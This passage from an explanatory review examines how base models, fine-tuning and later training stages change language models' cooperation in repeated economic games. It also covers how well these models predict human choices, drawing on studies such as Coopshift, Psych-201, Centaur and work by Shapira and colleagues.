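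Subtracting each stage's average from the next one's gives the contribution of each step in training:

fine-tuning: −8.1 − (−1.2) = −6.9

last stage: −10.9 − (−8.1) = −2.8

Fine-tuning on demonstrations therefore accounts for about 70% of the added sensitivity to history, but this estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only seven model families. The 95% confidence interval for the contribution of fine-tuning runs from about −13.7 to −0.2 points, and the interval for the last stage of training runs from −6.9 to +1.2. InternLM2 became less sensitive to history after fine-tuning, and the last stage of OLMo 3's training partly reversed the effect of fine-tuning.

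Each version played copies of itself, as in *The Memory Curse*, so these figures also include the effect of facing different partners. Over 200 rounds, a small difference in how the versions respond to a defection could grow into a large difference in cooperation.

### Were the base models cooperating?

With 40 rounds visible, models from both later training stages cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games. In the donation game, average cooperation fell from 54% in base models to 14% after fine-tuning and 10% after the last stage. A model that ignored the game and chose at random would also cooperate about half the time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that training removed an original goodwill.

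Model families differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table shows how often each version contributed in the public goods game with 40 rounds visible. The last column gives the base model's average claim in the traveler's dilemma, where 0 is the lowest, most competitive claim and 100 is the highest, most cooperative one.

| Family | Base model | After fine-tuning | After the last stage | Base model's claim, traveler's dilemma |
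|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 32 |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 27 |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 37 |
| Nemotron | 16% | 53% | 41% | 58 |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 86 |

The overall fall in contributions in this game comes entirely from three families whose base models contributed almost every time. Fine-tuning cut these families' contributions by more than 60 points. In the other four families, fine-tuning raised contributions by 11 points on average, and after the last training stage, those families contributed 20 points more than their base models.

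The last column gives reason to doubt that those three base models were generous. The more a base model contributed in the public goods game, the less it tended to claim in the traveler's dilemma. A general willingness to cooperate would produce the opposite pattern. A habit of choosing the first option could explain the results if the options were labeled in the same order as in *The Memory Curse*, with the cooperative action first in the other games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. SmolLM2's base model fits this explanation best. It cooperated at least 99% of the time in the public goods, common-pool, donation, volunteer's and assurance games, whatever the payoffs, and claimed close to the minimum in the traveler's dilemma.

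InternLM2's base model looks more like a random player. Its cooperation rate stayed between 35% and 46% in the same five games, although the incentives differ greatly from game to game.

The base models of OLMo 3 and Nemotron responded to incentives. They almost never donated, but they usually joined the assurance project, which gives a higher payoff than staying out if the others join too. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83% of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff a little and 30% when it reduced it a lot. Training made both families more sensitive to history, so the main result does not depend only on base models that did not respond to the game. But a model that always chooses the same option cannot react to a longer history, so the average of −1.2 for base models may partly reflect models that did not respond to the game at all.

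### Responses to payoffs

If the base models' cooperation was often habit or chance, training may have made the models' choices depend more on the game. How the models responded to payoffs is some evidence for this. Liu and colleagues varied the main payoff in each game over four values and fitted a straight line to the cooperation rates. The table shows how far cooperation fell along that line, in percentage points, from the most to the least favorable value.

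| Game | Change in payoffs | Base models | After fine-tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Return per unit contributed falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| Common pool | Taking more becomes more profitable | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Donation | Benefit to others per point given falls from 2.4 to 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Cost rises from 12.5% to 87.5% of the benefit | 9.8 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
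| Assurance | Gain from a successful project falls from 40% to 5% | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

The trained versions responded more in every game, although the difference between base and fine-tuned models was negligible in the volunteer's dilemma. Nearly all of the base models' response in that game came from OLMo 3 and Nemotron.

People also cooperate less when cooperation pays less, so training may have made the models more human-like in this respect, even where it lowered their cooperation. But the trained models still responded only slightly to changes in payoffs. When the return in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the cost of contributing a unit tripled from 0.2 to 0.6, but contributions fell by about 10 points. Among the students Dal Bó and Fréchette studied, lowering the reward for mutual cooperation cut first-round cooperation by up to 59 points. The games differ too much for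 an exact comparison, and *Coopshift* had no human participants.

### Single decisions, long games and last rounds

Liu and colleagues also asked the models for single decisions, with no history and no mention of later rounds. In the public goods game, the versions from the last stage contributed 8.6 points more than the fine-tuned versions in single decisions, but 0.8 points less over 200 rounds. The difference also reversed in the common-pool game, from +3.5 to −7.1 points, and in the volunteer's dilemma, from +2.7 to −7.3. A developer who tested these models only on single decisions could conclude that the last stage had made them more cooperative.

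The volunteer's dilemma was the only game in which the difference shifted in the same direction in all seven families. In the long public goods game, the last training stage raised Zephyr's contributions by 35 points and cut DeepSeekMath's by 32, so the average change of −0.8 doesn't represent either model.

In another test, every version received the same scripted histories with one of two instructions. According to one, the interaction would end after the current round. According to the other, there was a 99% chance of another round, the current action would be visible in later rounds, and the goal was to maximize long-run points.

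Averaged over the three stages, these instructions changed cooperation by 3 points or less in five of the seven games. Even in an announced last round, the models contributed 74% of the time in the public goods game, where contributing always lowers a player's own score. The effect grew with training in the common-pool game, where the prompt about continuing play raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after fine-tuning and 25 after the last stage.

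In the traveler's dilemma, the same prompt lowered claims by 13 points, although future rounds give players more reason to cooperate. The instruction to maximize points may explain the drop, since it also made several of Pal and colleagues' models defect. But the prompts differed in several ways, so the test cannot separate the effect of this instruction from that of a possible next round.

Finally, Liu and colleagues showed the two later stages identical records saved from public goods games. This removed the problem that different versions face different partners. Compared with hiding the records, showing them changed contributions as follows:

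| Instruction | After fine-tuning | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| The game may continue | −16 points | −22 points |
| This is the last round | −16 points | −12 points |

The models gave less after seeing the records of past behavior, even when no later round followed. They seem to respond to these records as conditional cooperators do. It is uncertain whether the last stage of training changed this response, because results varied widely between model families. The test also left out the base models, so it does not show whether fine-tuning changes how a model reacts to the same record.

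### Predicting what people choose

Comparing cooperation rates does not show which stage is closer to people. Other researchers therefore measure how well each version predicts human choices.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They gave each model the transcript of a participant's session up to a decision and recorded the probability p that the model assigned to what the person did next. The score is −ln p, averaged over responses, so a lower score means the model predicted people's behavior better.

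This score penalizes a model for being too certain. Suppose 70% of people cooperate in some situation. A model that predicts cooperation with probability 0.7 scores

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61,

while one that predicts it with probability 0.99 scores about 1.39. Both identify the more common choice, but the second makes no room for the people who defect.

In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models predicted people's responses worse than their base models did in almost every comparison. The gap averaged 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Overconfidence cannot fully explain this gap, because the post-trained models were also less accurate at identifying the response people gave.

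The effects are small but have grown in newer Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people. Telling either kind of model the participant's age, nationality and similar details hardly helped.

Binz and colleagues found the effect in every domain they studied, but it was largest in language and reasoning tasks. Their data also include public goods games and the repeated games of Akata and colleagues.

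*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the best evidence for games. It compares how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The data for the repeated games come from Akata and colleagues' human participants. Each model's score is the correlation between its predicted probabilities and people's choices.

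| Human decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds of multi-round game | 213 | 22 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-round games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' advantage in the multi-round games persisted when both models in a pair received the same prompt format, but its size varied by game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, the median difference in correlation was 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest. In bargaining, it was 0.22 for the smallest and 0.36 for the largest.

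In bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, post-trained models predicted better than base models in the first round, when there was no history, but base models predicted better from the second round on. In the first round of bargaining, the base model predicted better in 32 pairs and the post-trained model in 61. In later rounds, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4.

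Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves models' predictions towards what people ought to do. In the one-round games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with averages of 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions. Moving towards the equilibrium therefore makes predictions more accurate in one-round games, but it can make them less accurate in long games, where people retaliate and hold on to past patterns.

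The base models' success in later rounds may have a simpler explanation. People often repeat their last move, and a base model learned to continue patterns in text, so it could correctly predict a run of defections without understanding retaliation. Researchers could test this by scoring the models only on decisions where a person switched moves.

Predicting people's moves is also a different task from playing. A base model can predict a person's next choice from that person's history and still favor the first option when it plays against a copy of itself. The prediction studies therefore do not show that the base models in *Coopshift* played like people.

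### Training on human choices

Post-training can also make a model more like people if it learns to reproduce human choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller collection with over 10 million choices from 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They trained added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses.

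For participants it had not seen, the resulting model, Centaur, typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice each person made, compared with about 56% for the unmodified Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. On the same −ln p measure, their scores were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, respectively.

In one experiment, participants predicted the choices of either a person or an artificial player in four economic games. Centaur predicted the human choices with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. The participants had also found people easier to predict. Centaur predicted choices well in a set of economic games that was not in its training data.

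*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 critique, argues that researchers need to examine the training data closely before interpreting such results. The concern is reasonable because a new experiment may closely resemble one of the 160 that Centaur learned from. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving all logical reasoning studies out of the training data and testing Centaur on one. Centaur again did better than Llama, scoring 1.65 to Llama's 1.92 (lower is better).

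In the later work with Psych-201, Centaur also predicted people better on tasks outside its training data, with an effect size of 0.28. This gain is twice the average loss from training reasoning models. Less human-like behavior therefore results from what developers usually train for, and training on other data can reverse it.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares four newer "decision models", designed as stand-ins for people, with general language models, including Gemini Argon, in seven economic games. The decision models' choices were closer to the human distribution in every comparison, by 1 to 20% of the range of possible choices.

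### Which part of training is responsible

The most direct evidence that training changes cooperation comes from fine-tuning on demonstrations. In *Coopshift*, most of the added sensitivity to history appeared at this stage, and Mistral became far more cooperative when researchers fine-tuned it on cooperative reasoning traces. Demonstrations can therefore change cooperation in either direction. But the developers of the seven model families used different demonstrations, and nobody varied the content of the demonstrations within a family, so *Coopshift* cannot show which examples mattered.

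Another possible source is training that rewards answers people approve of. Shapira and colleagues suggest that human judges favor cooperative and fair answers. In a standard form of preference training, the ideal trained model gives answer x the probability

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀ is the model's probability before training, r is the reward, and β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behavior. The odds of cooperating rather than defecting are therefore multiplied by exp((r_C − r_D) / β). If a model starts at even odds, the reward for cooperating is 0.4 higher and β is 0.1, the odds become e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The model then cooperates 98% of the time. A modest preference among judges could in this way turn varied behavior into nearly uniform behavior.

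The formula shows that the mechanism is possible, but the claim that judges reward cooperation in games is still a conjecture. The higher contributions in single decisions after the last training stage fit this conjecture, but Zephyr's results fit it only partly. Preference training raised Zephyr's contributions in the long public goods game from 54% to 89% but lowered its donations from 27% to 15%, although cooperating in either game means giving something up for the group.

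A third possible explanation is game theory texts, since the best-known games and their solutions appear often in training data. A base model and its later versions share the same early training, so exposure to these texts cannot by itself explain why they differ. Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training reinforces the textbook answers, but this is also conjecture. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning copies of one base model on the same demonstrations, with and without game theory problems.

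Reinforcement learning on tasks with a single score, such as solving a mathematics problem, might lead a model to pursue its own points, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeekMath's last training stage reduced its cooperation from 36% to 4% in the public goods game and from 59% to 22% in the common-pool game. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron in more detail, following it through seven training stages.

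| Nemotron stage | Cooperation, single decisions | Cooperation, 40 rounds visible | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 50.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 66.1% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 63.4% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
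| Reinforcement learning on programming | 59.9% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 60.4% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Training Nemotron to follow instructions raised its cooperation in the long games by 17 points, while training on mathematics, programming and software repair changed it by about 2 points or less at each step. By the end of training, Nemotron cooperated as often as its base model, though it was still more sensitive to a long history. If Liu and colleagues had used the final version in their main comparison, they would have found almost no loss of cooperation in this model family.

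The mathematics training may have had little effect on Nemotron because three other stages came before it, whereas DeepSeekMath had only been fine-tuned first. But the comparison covers only these two model families, and many differences between them besides the order of training could explain the different results.

Nemotron's 17-point rise is also relevant to the differences between companies' models. Affonso found that which company developed a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability, and attributes this to training. Because Affonso compared only finished models, the study cannot show which stage of training is responsible. But if adding one stage can change cooperation by 17 points, a company could considerably change how much its models cooperate from one version to the next without intending to.
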